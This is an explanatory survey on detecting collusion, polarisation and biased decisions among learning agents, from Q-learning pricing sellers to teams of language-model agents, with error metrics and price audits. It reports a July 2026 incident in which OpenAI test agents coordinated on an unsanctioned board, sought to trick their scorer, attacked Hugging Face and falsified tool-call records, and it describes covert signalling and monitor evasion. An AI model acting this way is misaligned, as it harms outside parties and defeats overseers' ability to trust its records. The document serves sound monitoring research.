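# Detecting collusion, polarisation and biased decisions in systems of learning agents in near real time

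## Group failures in systems of learning agents and how a detector's errors are counted

A multi-agent system consists of two or more autonomous agents whose actions or messages affect one another. The agents may be programs that set prices or bid in auctions, or copies of a language model that divide up office work. Each agent can work as its designers intended while the group produces a result that nobody asked for. For example, prices may stay high, the agents may split into camps, or one class of applicants may fare worse than another. To detect such a result and act on it, an observer needs a norm (the group's intended behaviour, stated so that departures from it can be measured), a record of what the agents do, and enough time to step in.

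### Two kinds of system

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to choose actions with higher rewards more often. In Q-learning, a simple and common form, the agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the best next action. In a group, each agent's rewards depend on what the other agents do, and they are adjusting their tables too.

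A language-model agent is a text-writing model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, with a role set by written instructions. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a common layout for teams of these agents, in which a principal model divides a task among subordinate agents, which may call further tools. The agents' weights usually stay fixed while they work, and they adapt because their input text changes as messages and shared files build up.

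Pricing agents provide a detector with series of numbers, while language-model teams provide messages, tool calls and sometimes readings of the model's internal activity. The two kinds of system can overlap. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which language models set the prices and also converged on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

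### Collusion, polarisation and biased decisions

Collusion occurs when a subgroup acts together toward a goal that harms others or the system's intended objective. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), independent Q-learning sellers in a standard pricing game learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price (cited in Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

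In an invented example, two sellers each earn 50 a day at the competitive price and 80 at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 100 that day. But if the rival answers every cut with another, both earn 50 from the next day on, so the seller that cut first gains 20 once and loses 30 every day after. A learner that can see yesterday's prices will learn to assign a low value to cutting. This is tacit collusion, which agents sustain by reacting to one another's past actions. Language-model agents can also negotiate cartels in plain language or use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, according to *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*.

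Polarisation is the division of a population of agents into separated camps, as distinct from all of them becoming extreme together. For example, suppose six agents rate a proposal from 0 to 10, starting at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In each round, every agent replaces its rating with the average of all ratings within two points of its own, including its own. After six rounds, three agents are at about 3.3 and three at about 6.7. The camps are now more than two points apart, so neither moves again. A detector that measured only extreme views would register an improvement, because no agent holds one any longer, even though the six agents can no longer reach agreement.

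Biased decision dynamics are unequal treatment of groups of people that arises or grows through the agents' interaction. Suppose a marketing agent sends out 100 loan offers a week, at first 50 to the east of a town and 50 to the west. Everyone who gets an offer applies, and a credit agent approves about half the applicants from either side. In the first week it happens to approve 26 in the east and 24 in the west. The marketing agent is rewarded for approvals, so each week it moves ten offers to the side that had more approvals the week before. By the sixth week the west gets no offers. The credit agent has treated every applicant alike, and the marketing agent has never seen data on who lives where. If the two sides of town differ in ethnic make-up, the two agents have still shut one group out of credit.

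*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of language models in 16 languages, reports that group-level biases can emerge even when no individual agent shows any. This finding supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about how often real lending systems drift in this way.

### Why checks on single agents miss them

In each of these examples, inspecting one agent reveals nothing wrong. One seller's high price could reflect high costs, and averaging one's view with similar views is a reasonable habit. The fault is in the agents' combined behaviour, which is why Rose and colleagues treat detecting collusion as a joint inference over several agents. The detector also usually does not know which agents to suspect, and ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

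Developers mostly test the safety of language models with one model and one user, and several papers from 2026 suggest that good results in these tests do not carry over to teams. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own assignment and none is responsible for the safety of the whole system. The combination of a designated safety lead and a document setting out the system's safety requirements did the most to bring the teams' behaviour back to that of a single agent.

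Fixes can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *Delegated Misalignment*, which covers six frontier models, reports that tracing accountability through the hierarchy cut the rate at which DeepSeek's model delegated harmful work from 65.3% to 6.1%, but raised the rate at which GPT-5 carried out the harmful task in full from 36.7% to 53.1%. These experiments used test tasks, so they show that a team can behave differently from its individual agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. It is still unsafe to infer a team's behaviour from that of its members.

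People build agent teams to cooperate, so coordination is not suspect in itself. The survey of collusion risk lists distinguishing collusion from legitimate cooperation as an open research problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking skills on tens of thousands of agents it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The main outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

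About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had joined and sent more than a thousand messages. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

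Many of these agents had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark had made impossible, and the main project on the board was to find a general way to trick the automated scorer. The attack grew out of a search for clues about how the scorer worked. One coordinating agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and METR found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. In a record of only that one agent's performance, this would look like an ordinary failure.

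METR judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability would probably not have reached. But the agents never found their general trick in the period under study, and METR found it hard to say how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

The case fits the definition of collusion well, since a subgroup acted together towards an end that harmed an outside party. It is a weaker example of a failure that no single record reveals. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising, in their written reasoning, that it lay outside their tasks, so a monitor could have found evidence by reading the right transcript. Other groups leave much less evidence. In one environment that Rose and colleagues tested, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

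### Counting a detector's errors

A detector turns the records of a case into a score, and a higher score means a more suspect case. The operator picks a threshold, and a case that scores at or above it raises an alarm. The figures also depend on the choice of what counts as one case. For example, about 700 attackers make up more than half of the 1,200 agents on the message board, but at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. If cases are counted by incident, all the attackers together are one case.

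The table gives the scores of an imaginary detector on 100 runs of an agent team, ten of which involved collusion.

| Score | Runs with collusion | Innocent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.00 to 0.24 | 1 | 60 |
| All scores | 10 | 90 |

The base rate is the share of watched cases that are real failures, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector raises 17 alarms, 8 of them for real collusion. Its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of cases without collusion it flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real cases, is 8 out of 17, or 47%.

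In this table, more than half the alarms are false, even though the false-positive rate is 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of runs without the failure that raise an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision falls further as the failure becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

Rose and colleagues use the vocabulary of hypothesis testing for the same quantities. The null hypothesis is that no subgroup colludes. A type-I error is an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and a type-II error is the absence of an alarm when it is false. A test of level 0.10 keeps the probability of a type-I error at or below 10%, and the power of the test is what engineers call recall.

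Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 0.75, the imaginary detector raises six alarms, five of them correct, so precision rises to 83% and the false-positive rate drops to about 1%, but recall falls to 50%. The better setting depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

An operator can also use several detectors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that begins with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and sends suspect cases to model-based reviewers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on that system, the company tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts extra false alarms, because later layers can examine each flagged case with more computing power. The company also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that the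 probes clear, since it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. An operator needs a sample of this kind to know how much the first layer misses.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, pairing each of the 10 collusive runs with each of the 90 innocent ones gives 900 pairs. A pair counts as one if the collusive run is in a higher row, and as a half if both runs are in the same row. The total is 803, so the AUROC is 803/900, or 0.89.

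A detector can keep a high AUROC and still fail in use, because AUROC ignores the threshold. Suppose a new version of the agents lowers every score in the table by 0.25. The order of the cases does not change, so AUROC is still 0.89, but an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.50 now catches five collusive runs instead of eight. Something like this happens in practice. Rose and colleagues report that their best methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which the colluding agents signalled covertly. They also cite a follow-up by Das and colleagues (2026), who told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes, fitted to committee discussions rather than the card game, largely kept their ranking performance, but recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

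Recall on its own can also mislead, because a detector that flags every run has a recall of 100%. On the same card game, Claude Sonnet read transcripts with the help of a few worked examples and caught 11 of 20 collusive runs, a recall of 55%. Whether that is a good result depends on how many innocent runs it also flagged.

### Near real time

An alarm comes in near real time if it comes early enough to change the outcome, so the time allowed depends on how fast the harm unfolds. A trading program can complete an order in milliseconds, and a monitor meant to block the order must finish first, with no person involved. In the loan example, the drift takes weeks. A check in the third week finds the west of the town still getting 30 offers out of 100, and a weekly report would be frequent enough to allow the lender to correct the imbalance.

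Teams of language-model agents fall in between. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The pause could therefore come up to an hour after the first sign. The journalists Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents in the July incident carried out much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours, so a pause within an hour would have come soon enough to matter.

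A fast detector helps only if someone acts on its warnings. Metz and Stone also report that an internal OpenAI team had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The relevant delay therefore runs from the first recorded sign to the moment someone stops the agents, and computing the score may be the shortest part of it.

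Much of the published evidence on detection comes from audits. Idowu and colleagues define monitoring as continuous or periodic observation of actions, messages or logs for warning signs, and auditing as a deeper examination, often after the event, that can document what happened. In human markets the two work in sequence, with frequent screening to find suspicious patterns and forensic review to investigate them.

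METR's investigation was an audit, whose scope it agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack. The investigators spent six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading. The reading agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified tool-call records, though METR found this only in small tests. The reconstruction was therefore uncertain in places, even though the investigators had the complete story.

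A live monitor must decide during a run, using only the record so far. An AUROC computed on finished runs does not measure how early the score would have crossed the threshold. Rose and colleagues note that extending their tests over many turns would require sequential methods, which control the error rate while data are still arriving.

Replaying an old incident through a new monitor gives some idea of how soon it would have raised an alert. OpenAI did this with the July records, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in the original tests, and that the replay is the company's own reconstruction,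 without published independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded the system after the incident, knowing what had gone wrong, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar failure would be.

The firmer evidence on speed comes from a live case in September 2026. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That alert concerned one model crossing a network boundary, and a rule against that is much easier to write down than a rule that separates cooperation from collusion in a team.

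## Stating the norm and choosing what to record

The operator has to choose the norm before choosing a score, because the norm determines which behaviour a detector can flag and which records it needs.

### Four kinds of norm

An outcome benchmark is a result that the group ought to reach. For two competing sellers it is the competitive price, which an economist can estimate from costs and demand. For a team with a shared goal it is the best joint result. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents tests in which a formula scores every combination of the agents' choices, for example in assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients, and defines collusion by how far a coalition pulls that score down. A team of language models may miss the best combination even without colluding, so in practice the paper compares a run with what the same procedure yields without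 collusion. Benchmarks also go out of date. If fuel costs double, honest sellers raise their prices, and a detector that still uses last year's costs will flag them.

A rule of process concerns how the agents reach a result, for example which channels they may use. The isolation of OpenAI's test agents was such a rule, and the first message on their board broke it before the attack on Hugging Face began. A process rule can also forbid something that is harmless in itself but makes collusion easier. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price intentions, because the announcements let each company see what the others planned. Process rules are easy to check, but sellers who only match each other's public prices may break none of them.

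A statistical baseline describes what the monitored system usually does. Regulators of wholesale electricity markets screen bids and prices for sudden changes in pattern, such as prices bunching together or several producers holding back capacity at once. This approach doesn't require a theory of the right price, but it assumes that past behaviour was not collusive. Suppose an operator collects 100 past runs and sets the threshold so that only the five highest-scoring runs would have raised an alarm. If ten of those 100 runs were collusive and scored highest, the threshold falls in the middle of them, and the detector will miss about half of similar cases in future.

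The last kind of norm, a distributional target, sets how results should be distributed across groups of people. For example, a target of equal error rates requires that applicants who would repay a loan face the same chance of refusal whichever side of town they live on. The operator must also decide which step the target applies to. In the earlier loan example, checking approval rates against a target would have raised no alarm, because the credit agent treated both sides alike, but checking offers would have revealed a gap of 60 to 40 in the second week.

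Polarisation has no inherent norm, so an operator has to choose one. The operator might require a team to agree within ten rounds, which is an outcome benchmark, or compare the distance between the team's camps with the distance in earlier runs.

### Definitions of collusion

Most definitions of collusion combine several of these norms but differ on which parts are essential. Idowu and colleagues start with a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules that benefits the participants at others' expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that the coordination is secret, though it may be tacit.

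Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, require neither secrecy nor intention. As Rose and colleagues restate their reasoning, victims suffer the same harm from an open arrangement, and nobody should have to assume that a program intends anything. Their definition compares two joint policies. A policy is a plan of what an agent does in every situation, and a joint policy contains one plan for each agent. Let π be the reference policy, π′ the policy under suspicion, and U the reward an agent expects. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

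- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, of whom there are at least two, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim, of whom there is at least one.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

This works well where every agent has a score. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered pairs of language-model agents a private channel or secret hints in two four-player games. Points serve as utilities, so collusion means that the pair's points rise and the other players' fall.

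Rose and colleagues object that utilities are usually missing elsewhere, since it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences. They also object that agents may not remain colluders or victims for the whole of a run. The victim may also be outside the group, as in the July incident, which harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off.

Rose and colleagues' own definition omits utilities. It requires that all members of the subgroup have communicated with one another, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and that all of them then take an action the operator classes as harmful. A stricter version adds the causal condition that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. They use the weaker version because a monitor often cannot rerun events with a message removed. They mention Granger causality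 as an intermediate option, which requires that past messages improve the prediction of later harmful actions. An analyst can check this from the log alone.

### A pricing case and a committee case

The two sellers in the first section each earn 50 a day at the competitive price and 80 at the high price, and each answers any price cut with another cut. The high price benefits both sellers and harms the buyers, so the arrangement is weakly collusive, provided the operator has included the buyers among the agents. If the model contains only the sellers, the arrangement doesn't count as collusion because no agent in the model is harmed.

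Whether it is strongly collusive depends on how much the sellers value the future. Let d be the value today of one unit of money earned tomorrow. A seller who cuts gains 20 at once but loses 30 on every later day, and those losses are worth 30d/(1 − d) today. When d is 0.4 or more, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so neither seller has a reason to cut.

Now suppose that both sellers stopped trying other prices early in training and now charge the high price whatever the other does. The buyers pay as much as before. But either seller could earn 100 every day by cutting its price, because its rival would not respond, so the policies are not an equilibrium and the strong definition no longer applies. A rule against private messages flags neither this pair nor the earlier one. The weaker definition of Rose and colleagues can flag both, since each seller sees the other's prices and the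 operator has classed the high price as harmful. Their causal version separates the pairs. If the operator hides the rival's prices and lets the sellers go on learning, those that retaliated lose their reason not to cut, while those that ignored each other keep charging the high price.

The committee case comes from Rose and colleagues' benchmark, in which four agents vote on a choice between two options. In the collusive runs, some of the agents are first given a private channel, where they plan to steer the vote to the worse option, and then all four debate in the open. Suppose such a committee is choosing a hospital's supplier. Two members agree in private to back the worse firm and both vote for it, but the vote is tied and the hospital keeps its present, better supplier. A benchmark that measures outcomes would show no harm. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition does not apply either,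 because nobody gained or lost. Under Rose and colleagues' definition, the pair colluded, because the operator classes the two votes themselves as harmful. A rule against private channels would have flagged the pair before the vote, but it would also have flagged two members who used the channel to check a figure.

An honest mistake causes the opposite problem. Suppose there is no private channel, and a bad argument in the open debate persuades two members to vote for the worse firm in good faith. The weaker definition, read literally, counts them as colluders because they communicated and then acted harmfully. This matters little in a benchmark where the researchers chose the colluders themselves, but on a live committee, flagging them would be a false alarm.

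### Reference runs

After stating the norm, the operator needs to know how high the score can go when nothing is wrong. The null distribution is the spread of scores in that case. The most direct way to estimate it is to run matched controls, which repeat the set-up with only the suspect factor removed.

Rose and colleagues ran each of their 50 committee scenarios once with colluders and once without, so the subject of the debate cannot explain a difference in scores. But the runs without colluders also had no private conversation, so a detector could learn to recognise agents that have just had one, whatever they talked about. A tighter control would give two honest agents a private channel and something harmless to discuss.

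Timing has to match too, because agents' play can drift as their history grows. In one of their games, Zeng and Rudzicz introduced the secret tools at game 20 of a 50-game sequence, then compared the later games with the same games in sequences where nobody received a tool. Suppose the pair's average score rises from 10 to 14 after the offer, but rises from 10 to 12 over the same games without it. The tool then accounts for 2 of those 4 points. They repeated each condition with three random seeds, which may be enough to show a large effect but is far too few to estimate the score that only one innocent run in a hundred would exceed.

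Zeng and Rudzicz also ran a control with fair tools, openly available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both refused every secret tool explicitly described as unfair. Qwen accepted the fair tools every time, while Claude refused those too, so the models behaved differently despite having the same 100% refusal rate for the secret tools. When the researchers described the secret tools in neutral words, Qwen accepted the private channel in 58% of offers and Claude in 100%. A control run with slightly different instructions can therefore differ from the suspect run for reasons unrelated to collusion.

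A second way to obtain reference runs is to remove the communication. The agents keep their task, incentives and individual habits, but lose whatever they achieved by talking. Nakamura and colleagues do the reverse, adding a secret channel to a team that had none and observing what changes. Either comparison shows whether the channel matters, but honest cooperation depends on messages as much as collusion does, so a change in the score is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing. Agents that coordinate by watching each other's actions will still do so unless the operator hides the actions too. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a single replay without messages could differ from the original by chance, and the operator needs several.

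### Shuffled logs

Often an analyst has only the log of a live system and no control runs. The analyst can then scramble the log in a way that destroys only the suspected pattern, and recompute the score. Suppose two bidders take turns to bid high, a common way of sharing out contracts. The table shows their bids in four auctions, followed by three ways of scrambling them.

| Log | Bidder A | Bidder B |
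|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 1, 9, 1, 9 |
| Bids exchanged between bidders in auctions 2 and 3 | 9, 9, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 9, 9 |
| A's bids moved by one auction | 1, 9, 1, 9 | 1, 9, 1, 9 |
| First two auctions exchanged with the last two | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 1, 9, 1, 9 |

Exchanging bids between agents within an auction preserves the set of bids in each auction and destroys the record of who made them. This suits a score that measures lasting roles, but it is useless for one that counts auctions with exactly one high bid, because that count stays at four. Moving one agent's series in time preserves each agent's bidding pattern and destroys the alignment between agents, so the count drops to zero. Exchanging whole blocks of auctions preserves everything within each block and destroys the order of the blocks. Here the bidders' cycle is exactly one block long, so the exchange returns the original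 log and the test could never detect the bidders. Moving A's bids by two auctions would fail in the same way.

To test for the pattern, the analyst computes the score on the real log and on a few hundred scrambled copies. The p-value is the chance of a score at least as high as the real one if the pattern is absent. If there are 200 copies and the real score is higher than all of their scores, the p-value is about 1 in 201, or 0.5%.

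The choice of null can reverse the result. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Because they all received the same feedback, their guesses could move together without coordination. Riedl tested whether two agents' current guesses together provided information about their next guesses that neither provided alone. He ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions: the plain rules, the rules with an invented personality for each agent, and the personalities with advice to think about what the others might do.

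In one version of the test, Riedl removed each agent's steady trend and compared what was left with block-shuffled logs. The groups with plain rules and those with personalities alone showed clear joint structure (p ≤ 0.0004), while the groups advised to think about others showed none (p = 0.99). Riedl then subtracted the behaviour of simulated naive agents, which search for the number by repeatedly halving the range and ignore one another. Only the advised groups stood out in this comparison (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. A p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence after so many variants of a test. The two comparisons also picked out different groups, so an operator who had used only one would have flagged the wrong groups by the standard of the other.

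If two sellers both follow the cost of fuel, their prices rise and fall together even without collusion. Shifting one price series in time removes this link as well as any link caused by collusion. The real log then scores far above the shifted copies, and the sellers wrongly appear to be colluding. The analyst has to subtract the effect of fuel costs before shifting the series.

In message logs, length can mislead in the same way as fuel costs. Two people who both write long messages will seem to match each other's style, because long messages contain more words of every kind. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) used shuffled dialogue to test whether people adapt to each other turn by turn after controlling for length. They did in one set of conversations, but in discussions among Wikipedia editors, the test could not rule out that context explained the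 remaining similarity.

### What to record, and who can

The records needed depend on the norm and the null. A null that exchanges bids between agents requires stable identities, which are hard to maintain because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost. The log should therefore include the model version and instructions behind every action. A null that shifts a series in time requires a common clock. Rose and colleagues' definition counts an observed price as communication, so applying it requires a record of what each agent could see and when.

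| Record | Who can obtain it | How soon | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as votes and bids | The system's operator; a market authority for bids | At each step | Collusion with or without messages; camps in voting |
| Prices | Anyone, where prices are public | Within seconds on an online platform; later in official returns | Tacit collusion and price-fixing |
| Messages | Whoever runs the channel | At once, plus the time to read them | Open agreements; opinions moving apart |
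| Tool calls | Whoever runs the tools | At once | Forbidden channels; steps that carry out a plan |
| Activations | The model's developer, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | During the run | Signs of collusion that the agents never put into words |
| Outcomes by group | The deciding organisation, if it holds data on group membership | Decisions at once; errors after months or years | Unequal treatment |

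A monitor should record both messages and actions. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned in their messages to collude but then often chose innocent actions, so a monitor that read only the messages would have overstated the harm. A log of actions alone can show a loss to the team but not whether any agent planned it. Outsiders rarely see private messages, but Idowu and colleagues cite a proposal by Duso and colleagues (2025) to screen firms' public statements for signals to their rivals.

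A log of approved channels also necessarily omits messages sent elsewhere. A monitor that read only the approved channels would have missed everything on the July agents' board. Records of tool calls and network traffic can show agents opening an unapproved channel. Those records should come from the server that runs the tool, since some of the July agents falsified the tool calls in their own transcripts.

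Records of outcomes by group take the longest to complete. A lender knows within a day whom it refused, but it learns only after months or years which borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It may also have no data on ethnicity, which someone must then collect or estimate before comparing ethnic groups.

Activations are the hardest record for an outsider to get. A company that rents a model through a developer's online service normally receives only the text, which is why Rose and colleagues worked with open-weight models. An operator of an open-weight model need not store every activation if it keeps the exact input text and the model version. It can recompute the activations later by running the text through the model again, though too late for a live alarm.

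## Detecting collusion in prices and bids

Prices and bids are often the only records an outsider can get, and most methods for finding collusion among learning agents start from them. Much of this work builds on the simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which Q-learning sellers came to charge more than the competitive price.

### The simulated sellers and the collusion index

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, reran that simulation with a slightly different grid of prices. Two sellers with equal costs and no instruction to cooperate choose from fifteen prices. Each remembers only the last pair of prices and tries random prices less and less often over a million periods.

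The usual score for such a run is the collusion index, which places the sellers' profit between competition and monopoly:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If two sellers would each earn 50 a day under competition and 80 by pricing like a single monopolist, an average profit of 71 gives an index of 0.7. Because the index is based on profit rather than price, a price only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels also gives 0.70 in a three-price version of the same market.

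When the simulated sellers valued next period's profit at 95% of this period's, the index averaged 0.65 over 500 runs and never fell below 0.13. When they valued it at 10%, the average was 0.20. This fits the earlier two-seller example, in which only patient sellers could sustain the high price. But an auditor seldom knows the costs and demand needed to compute the index, so researchers mostly use it to check other detectors.

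Later results are mixed. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired sellers from different training runs, the average index dropped from 0.65 to 0.14, because each program had learned to deal with one particular rival. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let sellers change their prices at different moments. Collusion weakened, most of all among sellers that kept no record of past prices, but largely persisted among those that could see the rival's current price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, review findings on both sides. Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that experimented enough, while Hansen and colleagues found high prices with another family of algorithms, where sellers' experiments were sometimes synchronized. The review also notes that there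 is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

The language-model sellers studied by Fish and colleagues priced above the competitive level, as the Q-learners did. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Lin and colleagues (2024). It puts the price rises reported for pricing agents at around 22%, falling to between 7% and 10% when the agents differ from one another.

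### Screens on price levels and variance

A price-level screen compares prices with an estimate of the competitive price, or with prices in a similar market where collusion is unlikely. A variance screen flags prices that move too little. Competing sellers change their prices when costs or rivals' offers change, while cartel members have reason to keep an agreed price fixed, because any change could look like cheating. Both screens need only prices, and a computer can update them within seconds of each new price.

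A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), described by Bichler and colleagues, shows how a comparison market helps detect collusion. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both had adopted pricing software. In areas with a single station, prices did not change. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The evidence comes from a real market, but it is an average over many stations and does not identify which of them colluded.

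Investigators have also found an ordinary cartel in which people made the agreement and used pricing software to carry it out. Bichler and colleagues mention this British case, in which online poster sellers used simple algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

Chassang and colleagues (2022) looked beyond price levels and used all participants' bids and the auction rules to test whether firms' bids in real procurement auctions were compatible with competition. Xu and colleagues accept that such screens have real power to detect non-competitive bidding.

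A list of convicted cartels is a poor basis for estimating a screen's error rates. It leaves out undetected cartels, so a screen tuned on it may miss kinds that nobody has found yet. It also leaves out markets without collusion, which are needed to estimate the false-positive rate.

Learning sellers make the variance screen less reliable. A program that is still experimenting changes its prices often, whether or not it colludes. Collusive prices can also vary a lot. In a simulation by Klein (2021), Q-learners that took turns setting prices learned to undercut each other step by step and then raise their prices sharply again, which kept the average price high.

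### The calibrated-regret audit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) defines competition separately for each seller. Under this definition, a seller is not colluding if it does about as well as it could have against the prices its rivals actually set. Regret measures how far it falls short of the best it could have done.

The two sellers from the first section each earn 80 a day at the high price. Either could have earned 100 by cutting its price while the rival's stayed the same, so each has a regret of 20 a day. The calculation leaves out the rival's retaliation by design, so a seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation appears to be passing up profit.

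For a seller that uses several prices, the audit needs a finer definition. Let p_t be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and x_t(p) the amount it would have sold at price p in that round. A swap rule σ replaces each price the seller used with another price, the same way every time. Over T rounds, the calibrated regret is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) · x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) · x_t(p_t)]

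In other words, it is the most the seller could have gained per round by systematically swapping its prices for others.

Suppose a hotel with nine rooms has a cost of 40 per occupied room. Half its nights are quiet and half are busy.

| Price | Rooms sold, quiet night | Profit, quiet night | Rooms sold, busy night | Profit, busy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 360 | 9 | 540 |
| 120 | 2 | 160 | 9 | 720 |
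| 160 | 1 | 120 | 5 | 600 |

The hotel charges 100 on quiet nights and 160 on busy ones, and earns 480 a night on average. If it had charged 120 whenever it charged 160, it would have earned 120 more on each busy night, or 60 more per night overall. No other price would have earned more on the nights it charged 100, so its calibrated regret is 60.

External regret, a weaker and more common measure, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price for all nights would have earned. The three prices would have earned 450, 440 and 360, all less than the hotel's 480, so it has no external regret. The profit the hotel makes from knowing which nights are busy can therefore mask an inflated busy-night price. Hartline and colleagues use calibrated regret for this reason. Their definition also allows every hotel in town to raise its price on busy nights, because responding to known demand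 is not collusion.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, strengthen the case against external regret, the weaker measure. They construct a market in which neither seller has special knowledge, yet one can lead the other to prices above equilibrium while both have vanishing external regret. This cannot happen when both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret.

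### What passing and failing mean

An auditor cannot see what the hotel would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the audit relies on sellers whose algorithms choose prices partly at random and log the probabilities. Suppose the algorithm charges 120 on one busy night in ten and sells nine rooms when it does. The auditor divides nine by the 10% probability and counts 90 rooms for that night and none for the other nine. The average over the ten nights is then nine rooms, which is the correct figure for a price of 120.

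The 2024 audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log, which are the estimated sales at the next lower price that the seller might have charged. The result is called pessimistic regret, and the burden of showing that the seller competes still falls on the seller.

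The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost either, but can take a range of possible costs and use the one that gives the lowest regret. If the hotel's cost could be anywhere from 30 to 50, regret is lowest at 50, where it is still 40 a night. If the range extends to 70, the lowest regret is zero, because a hotel with a cost of 70 would earn 450 on a busy night whether it charged 120 or 160.

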